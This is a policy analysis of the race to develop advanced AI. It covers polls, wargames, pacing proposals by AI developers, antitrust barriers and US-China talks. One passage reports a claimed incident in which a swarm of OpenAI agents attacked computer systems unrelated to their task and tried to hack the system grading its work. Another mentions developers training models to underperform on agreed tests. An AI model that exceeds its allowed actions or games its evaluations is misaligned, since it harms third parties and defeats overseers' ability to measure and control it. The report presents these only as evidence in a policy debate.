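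Similar questions go back to 2024, when AIPI asked voters about being the first country to get extremely powerful AI, as Time reported. Change Research published the earlier poll in *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. The Quinnipiac result in the table comes from *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026).

| Poll | What caution might cost, in the question | Chose caution | Chose speed or fewer rules |
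|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024, in Time | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% in each party | – |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Gallup, 2025, in Vigers and Lall | Slower AI development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, in International Business Times | Staying at the forefront of innovation | 81% | 14% |

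Support for caution is high in every row, whether or not the question mentions a rival. But some of the wording favours caution. AIPI described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter who feared China had a reason to choose it. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked which danger was worse, and a plurality considered the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. The group concluded that the threat from China could weaken support for restrictions, though rapid development remained a minority position.

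A survey experiment can isolate the effect of mentioning a rival by changing only that detail for a random part of the sample, whereas separate polls also differ in their samples and the rest of their wording. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz used such an experiment and found that Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Gallup's work with the Special Competitive Studies Project similarly found that support for AI-enabled weapons depended on other nations developing them first. Mentioning a rival may therefore affect opinions about weapons more than opinions about safety rules for companies.

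Polls on working with other countries are harder to interpret. In Vigers and Lall's survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, 19% with only the closest allies, and 14% alone. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% preferred that it act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans did not. Neither question was about a deal with China to limit AI, so people who like working with allies might still oppose one.

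### Opinion in China and other countries

Chinese respondents are much more positive about AI than American respondents. In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of people in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's 2026 survey, also of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

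Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and prosperous than the population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. The questions also do not test whether people who like AI products want an AI race. A person who expects AI to improve hospitals could still favour a slower and safer route to superintelligence.

Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Lack of experience with AI therefore does not explain the nervousness in the West. Gallup called this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West".

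People also disagree about which country is ahead. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports on a poll of over 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Respondents in 11 of those countries, including Britain, France and Canada, saw China as the leader. Just over half of the Americans polled named the United States, but in Pew's June survey, 12% of Americans thought their country was more advanced in developing AI and 36% thought China was. Pew also let people answer "about equal" or "not sure", and 51% did, which probably explains part of the difference.

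Pew's respondents were three times as likely to say that China was ahead in AI as to say that the United States was, although the best released American models were still months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A similar mistake about Soviet missiles, known as the missile gap, helped build support for more weapons during the Cold War. In the AI polls, however, the belief that China is ahead has not stopped most Americans from wanting slower AI development.

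### Why concern may not change votes

The public still considers domestic preparation a priority despite fear of losing the race. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly under half did about competing with China. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 adults in June, found that 66% supported training programmes that teach people AI skills at work.

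Poll respondents can call every goal very important without giving anything up, but a legislature has to decide which programmes to fund. The trade-off questions do name a downside, slower AI development, but many respondents do not want AI to develop quickly anyway. Asking whether they would pay higher taxes for retraining or accept a weaker army would be a harder test of their support.

Voters who want caution also have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which runs one of the surveys in Roser's comparison, says concern is bipartisan and "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". A politician who would gain little from acting on AI may prefer to campaign on prices or immigration.

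Concern about AI seems more likely to affect elections when it is about something people can see. It is easier to organise a campaign against a building that might raise local electricity bills than against a model that nobody outside a company has seen. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 31% strongly. Fortune notes that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections.

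Agreement between the parties may not last. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 44%. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around 1 June, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, 12 points more than in the AP-NORC poll in September. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have changed some minds between the two polls, but YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the difference is not reliable evidence of a trend.

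Legislation does match public opinion on one issue. In AIPI's report, only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, and Congress has repeatedly declined to impose such a ban. But governors and parents' groups also lobbied against it, so public opinion may not have decided the votes.

### Exercises with governments and companies

In wargames and tabletop exercises, participants play decision-makers who have to act before they know what a rival will do. In the longest series on AI races, Intelligence Rising, teams play leading AI companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. The teams choose what to research and which policies to adopt, and they can negotiate with or steal from one another. Facilitators decide what happens as a result.

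*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 AI race simulation games over four years. It reports that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, then tested their robustness. Cybersecurity mattered repeatedly, because a team has to protect its models to keep a lead. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game dramatically.

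The recurring themes in the summary mostly concern security and diplomacy, and don't include jobs or incomes. The theme closest to domestic policy is the difficulty of aligning companies' interests with the country's, which governments would also face if they wanted their developers to obey a slowdown. Players may think less about social problems when they are competing, or the game may simply reward attention to technology and power.

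These findings come from facilitators' impressions and do not measure how often players raced or cooperated. Several authors also helped design the game. If its rules make an uncontrolled superintelligence likely after a race, players who race will usually end in disaster, and repeating the game 43 times cannot show whether those rules are realistic.

RAND's "Day After" exercises put more emphasis on problems at home. In *Robot Insurgency*, a 2025 exercise, participants acted as the president's senior national security advisers during a large cyberattack on the United States. At first they did not know whether a foreign state, criminals or AI systems acting on their own were responsible. What they wanted to do depended on who or what was behind the attack, because a government cannot deter a rogue program the way it can deter another government.

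RAND's lessons were largely about preparation. It recommended faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, infrastructure that can keep working during an attack, and response plans and communication channels with foreign governments set up before a crisis. But all the players were on the American side, so the exercise cannot show how often two governments would cooperate. The scenario also began with an attack on American infrastructure, so the players' attention to infrastructure is unsurprising. A scenario that began with a Chinese breakthrough might have led the same people to discuss how to speed up.

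### Laboratory games with real money

Players in a tabletop exercise lose nothing if their country is destroyed. In laboratory games, participants can at least lose money, and researchers can repeat the game with many groups. Researchers have done little laboratory work on AI races themselves, but economists and biologists have studied games with the same basic problem, in which everyone benefits from restraint but each person is tempted to leave it to others.

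In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds, each group had to pay €120 into a common fund. If a group fell short, its members risked losing everything they had kept.

A fair share was €20, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. When the risk of loss after a failure was 90%, a player who had paid nothing could expect to keep only 0.1 × 40 = €4. Paying was clearly better for everyone, but only five of the ten groups reached the target. At a 50% risk, a player who had paid nothing could expect to keep €20 after a failure, the same as for paying a fair share and succeeding, and only one group in ten reached the target. At a 10% risk, none did. Higher risk encouraged restraint, as the models of AI races predict, but half of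 the groups missed the target even when players were told that the risk was 90%.

The students knew exactly how much they had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew the threshold for catastrophe with groups that knew only its range. Most of the groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, and almost none of the others did. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know their safety threshold, but real AI developers do not, so cooperation may be harder than the model implies.

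The number of players also matters. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested a game in which everyone earned the most if all chose the highest level of effort, but one low choice reduced the earnings of everyone who had chosen high. In groups of 14 to 16 people, choices soon fell to the lowest level. When the same two people played each other repeatedly, most pairs reached the best result. An understanding between Washington and Beijing may therefore be easier to sustain than one among many companies. But the pairs saw the result of each round immediately and could try again, while a government may learn too late that a rival has been racing in secret.

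### Comparing the public with the players

A majority of voters polled by Change Research wanted stricter rules even if China took the lead. The players in Intelligence Rising seem less willing to risk a rival taking the lead, although many of their teams looked for agreements.

Voters in a poll and players in an exercise may choose differently even if they share the same values. The voters choose a policy in general, without having to respond to a Chinese move or take responsibility for the result. The players have a team to protect and do not know what the other side is doing, so even those who prefer joint restraint may race for fear that their rival will. People who volunteer for an AI exercise also probably consider the technology more important than most voters do.

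Research on nuclear weapons suggests that decision-makers are not always more aggressive than the public. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Pauly examined 26 wargames that American officials and strategists played between 1958 and 1972, and found the players generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Yet in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino found that a majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. The players were more restrained than the public, though the surveys came decades after the games.

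More controlled exercises could show what makes officials hold back. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which 214 national security experts faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with some details varied between teams. Organisers of an AI race exercise could test the effect of trust in the same way, by telling half of the teams that inspectors had confirmed a rival's pause, giving the other half only the rival's promise, and counting how many in each group kept racing.

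## The record of agreements among AI developers

Anthropic's in-house institute wrote in a 2026 essay that it expected the company to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A player in a trust game would respond the same way. AI companies have made several public promises about safety since 2023, but none sets a common limit on how fast they may develop AI.

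### How competition between companies feeds competition between states

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and staff to its rivals. Beijing may see the American companies' combined speed as a national effort, whatever the US government intends. If Chinese developers speed up in response, each American company can cite China as another reason not to slow down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this reasoning. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's institute similarly argued that if one company paused, another would take the lead, and that if less cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe.

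An agreement among American companies could also ease the race between states if it somewhat slowed AI development, because the current pace alarms Beijing. But its supporters would have to answer the objection that it gives China time to catch up.

### Early promises

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

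Later in 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Among other things, the companies promised to test models before release and protect the models' weights. They did not promise to slow development. The Trump administration has also relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

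### The case for pacing

In July 2026, as AI was doing more of AI developers' research, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Among them were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories warned that automated research might advance AI faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

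Amodei did ask, on 12 September. One of his reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. He wrote that this had been drastically speeding up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident in August. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being told to. He also wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group and that the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its work.

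Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His account calls for some caution because he competes with OpenAI, though he also acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. The forecast is his own judgement, and the incident shows only that agents can behave this way at their current level of ability.

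Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
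- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and expected progress to "still seem fast".

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements and said companies could start reassuring each other without waiting for a law. This was more than the 2023 letter achieved, but in agreeing, none of the three accepted a particular speed.

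### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

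1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

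The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The two-page accord leaves open turning these measures into law later, but creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

These layers, much like those in a bank's compliance system, could catch a company that ignores its own rules, but they do not limit how fast a company that passes every check may develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The third layer is also weaker than Amodei's first step, because an auditor can assess controls on occasional visits without working inside the company.

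### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months after his first essay, Amodei (2026) outlines five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep self-improvement from becoming fully recursive, and would pace the frontier more generally. The assessments, audits and evaluators would make a company's safety work visible to outsiders, much as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are meant to do, but the speed limits would be new. Anthropic's institute describes full recursive self-improvement as the point at which a system can design and develop its successor entirely by itself, so the limits would have to cover research inside the company as well as released products.

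Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws. Amodei later wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had obeyed the new rules.

Anthropic's clearest action so far has been to give access to embedded evaluators, who have begun work at the company. Amodei presents this and other voluntary measures as first steps towards following all five principles. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

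### Measuring the pace

Companies could not keep to a limit on how fast they develop AI without a measure of speed that their rivals accept. The obvious candidate is training compute, because outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened the case for this measure on 4 December 2026, when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An outside paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability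 that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, so a fixed cap on training compute would become looser every year. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limiting the chips available for experiments might slow a company even where a cap on each training run would not.

Another approach is to measure what models can do. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. An agreement could in principle limit the doubling to once every eight months, which would reduce the yearly increase to about 2.8 times. Epoch AI's index is a broader measure, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

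Test scores show how fast capabilities are growing, but not whether AI is causing the growth. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, though it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress.

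This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but readers cannot check it fully. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help others go faster. The estimate also covers only one company. Progress may have sped up less on messier work than on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers and are therefore the easiest to train models on.

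Any of these measures would become harder to trust once companies had a reason to make their progress look slow. A developer could keep its best model in-house, or train a model to do badly on the agreed tests. Embedded evaluators would make both harder, because they can examine a model long before customers see it.

### Releases since September

The companies kept releasing stronger models after they had endorsed pacing:

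- On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.
- On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, although only selected users had access.
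- On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index. The previous record was 169.
- By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI found roughly level with Fable 5.2.
- On 18 November, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks.

None of these releases broke a promise, since nobody had promised a particular speed, but the September agreement produced no obvious slowdown. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, Fable 5.2's five-point advance equals about four months of progress, and Epoch AI found that the model's score was above the previous trend. The clearest case of restraint is OpenAI's decision to shelve a planned release for safety reasons. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but a newer model followed within two months.

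Releases are an imperfect guide to the speed of progress, because a company might release more models with smaller differences between them, or have done most of the work on a model before September. METR's estimate of that speed inside Anthropic is harder to dismiss. In November the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement that called the pursuit of self-improving AI "breakneck".

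Amodei's defence is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's good practices attract staff and customers, which pushes other companies to adopt the same practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify that race.

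### Why competition law is an obstacle

It might be illegal for the leading American AI companies to agree to slow down together, even if they all wanted to. The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means illegal whatever their justification. A classic example is an agreement to limit output, and Felstead warns that a joint pause might count as one, since rivals would promise each other to stop developing products.

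Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

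The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure. It is higher if each signs a contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test then holds back another company's product. It is highest if the companies make a formal agreement with each other. Inspections, penalties and duties to notify other developers make a pause credible, but they also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

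The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model avoid this problem because they need no contract. Each watches the other and races if the other does. American law generally lets companies respond to their rivals' visible behaviour, so public reports from embedded evaluators might support this kind of restraint. But companies would find it hard to agree on what should start or end a pause without talking to each other.

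On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of all paying customers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own or asks the government for rules. Public statements of agreement are weaker evidence than a signed deal, but the case shows that even discussing pacing can expose companies to a lawsuit.

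### What governments could permit

Cooperation that does not hold back a product is easier to defend under antitrust law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) writes that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of an antitrust investigation may deter companies from trying them. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves companies more room for such work than the debate suggests.

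Amodei asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" so that developers could agree on pace. Officials have several ways to provide some protection from competition law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, opened an inquiry in February 2026 into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The guidance would build on guidelines from 2000 that the agencies have since withdrawn, as a comment from the Mercatus Center explains. The new guidance could state when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

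Congress could go further and pass an antitrust exemption. An article in Lawfare suggests modelling it on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats. Earlier in 2026, senators sought to include a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

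In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether rivals who slow down for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance or prompt review letters. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Guidance would suit conversations and shared tests better than a binding slowdown. It can reassure companies about federal enforcers, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach defined thresholds, since companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The law would also bind a company that refused to join a voluntary agreement. He considers such a law the least likely option in the near term.

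### Who would check the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine the banks heavily.

Pay is another weakness. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the company's funders pay evaluators that much, the evaluators depend on people with a stake in the result. If evaluators earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than modern bank supervision. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR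 lacks the staff and independence to restrain Anthropic and that the company can revoke METR's authority.

METR's recent work partly supports both sides. METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. The evaluators seem able to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but they cannot force the company to publish the evidence or act on it. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have some of the legal backing that Karpf wants.

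### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Several critics think the leading companies want to keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration has called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), written from a different political direction, calls the request "a ruse".

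Amodei's company is among the leaders and is preparing to go public, so it has much to gain from rules that keep others behind. But Trump complained that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A single rule is unlikely to both protect the leaders and bankrupt AI companies, and its effect depends on what it limits. Expensive audits for every developer would favour companies that can easily afford them, while a speed limit only at the frontier would let smaller companies catch up with the leaders. A private agreement is the most worrying version, because the leaders could set terms that suit them and customers would have no say.

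### Whether slowing helps China

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would not end the United States' lead. Mowshowitz summarises his second essay as arguing that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, such as tighter controls on chips.

Whether that is true depends on how fast each side is moving. Suppose American companies are 12 months away from a dangerous level of ability, and Chinese companies are seven months behind them. If the Americans work at half speed, they gain the extra year that Amodei wants and arrive after 24 months. Chinese companies working at full speed arrive first, after 19 months.

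The result changes if AI has recently doubled the speed of American research but not of Chinese research. Suppose the American companies are again 12 months away at the new speed, and the seven-month gap is measured at the old speed. If the Americans return to the old speed, they again arrive after 24 months, but the Chinese companies now need 31. The Americans would give up only the recent acceleration and keep their seven-month lead.

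METR's evidence is too narrow to show which case is closer to the truth, because METR found the doubling at one company. Chinese developers may be speeding up too, partly by learning from American models. A unilateral slowdown is therefore much riskier if it does more than undo the recent acceleration. Longer delays would need limits on Chinese development or China's agreement, which is why Amodei's plan includes a third step. In September, Washington and Beijing set up a hotline for AI incidents, which he has praised as a start.

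### Time for public deliberation

Most of Amodei's case for gaining time concerns alignment research. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are strong enough for researchers to learn from them what goes wrong. He also writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would allow more time for "the necessary public deliberations". Anthropic's institute similarly warned that a pause by one company would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

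A slower pace would help researchers sooner than it would help the public. Companies already have the staff and models for alignment research, so they could use the extra time immediately. Legislatures would first have to decide to use the time, and neither the three steps nor the five principles include a way to hold a public debate or prepare workers for what comes next. If companies slowed down by private agreement, the extra year could pass without legislatures making that decision. A slowdown that needed a new law would at least require a debate in Congress, and legislators could use the same law to fund help for workers or set a date for reviewing whether development should speed up again.

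## The record of talks and controls between governments

Limits on American companies alone would eventually let Chinese companies overtake them, so a long slowdown would need some understanding between the two governments. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI, and the United States is trying to slow China down by restricting its access to chips.

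### The AI summits of 2023–25

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration created no duties, but governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI's risks, and Britain and the United States announced public institutes to test advanced models.

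In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was the closest the summits came to a promise of restraint. But each company chose its own level, and no government could punish a company for ignoring it. China's government took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

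France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Four months later, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American testing institute.

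The scientific report and the institutes were probably the most useful results because they gave governments people who could evaluate models themselves. There is no sign that the declarations slowed anyone down.

### Talks under President Biden

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese, led by a diplomat responsible for North America, objected to American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

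In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to verify compliance. But the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China had not done so before the Lima meeting. The statement also addresses one of the dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, that a state falling behind might hand its launch decisions to a computer.

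### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Around that time, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals from the visit. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was more positive, crediting the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted better relations in general to gain time and avoid new tariffs or export controls.

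Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI at trade talks on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Xi visited Washington on 23–25 September. He urged safeguards for AI and Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

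Both governments published the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which are almost the same length but differ in several details.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
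| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference matters little while American officials apply the term to all AI. If they later used it only for very advanced systems, the two governments might disagree about which accidents they had to report.

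Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the full Chinese list, reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop problems from escalating.

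### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

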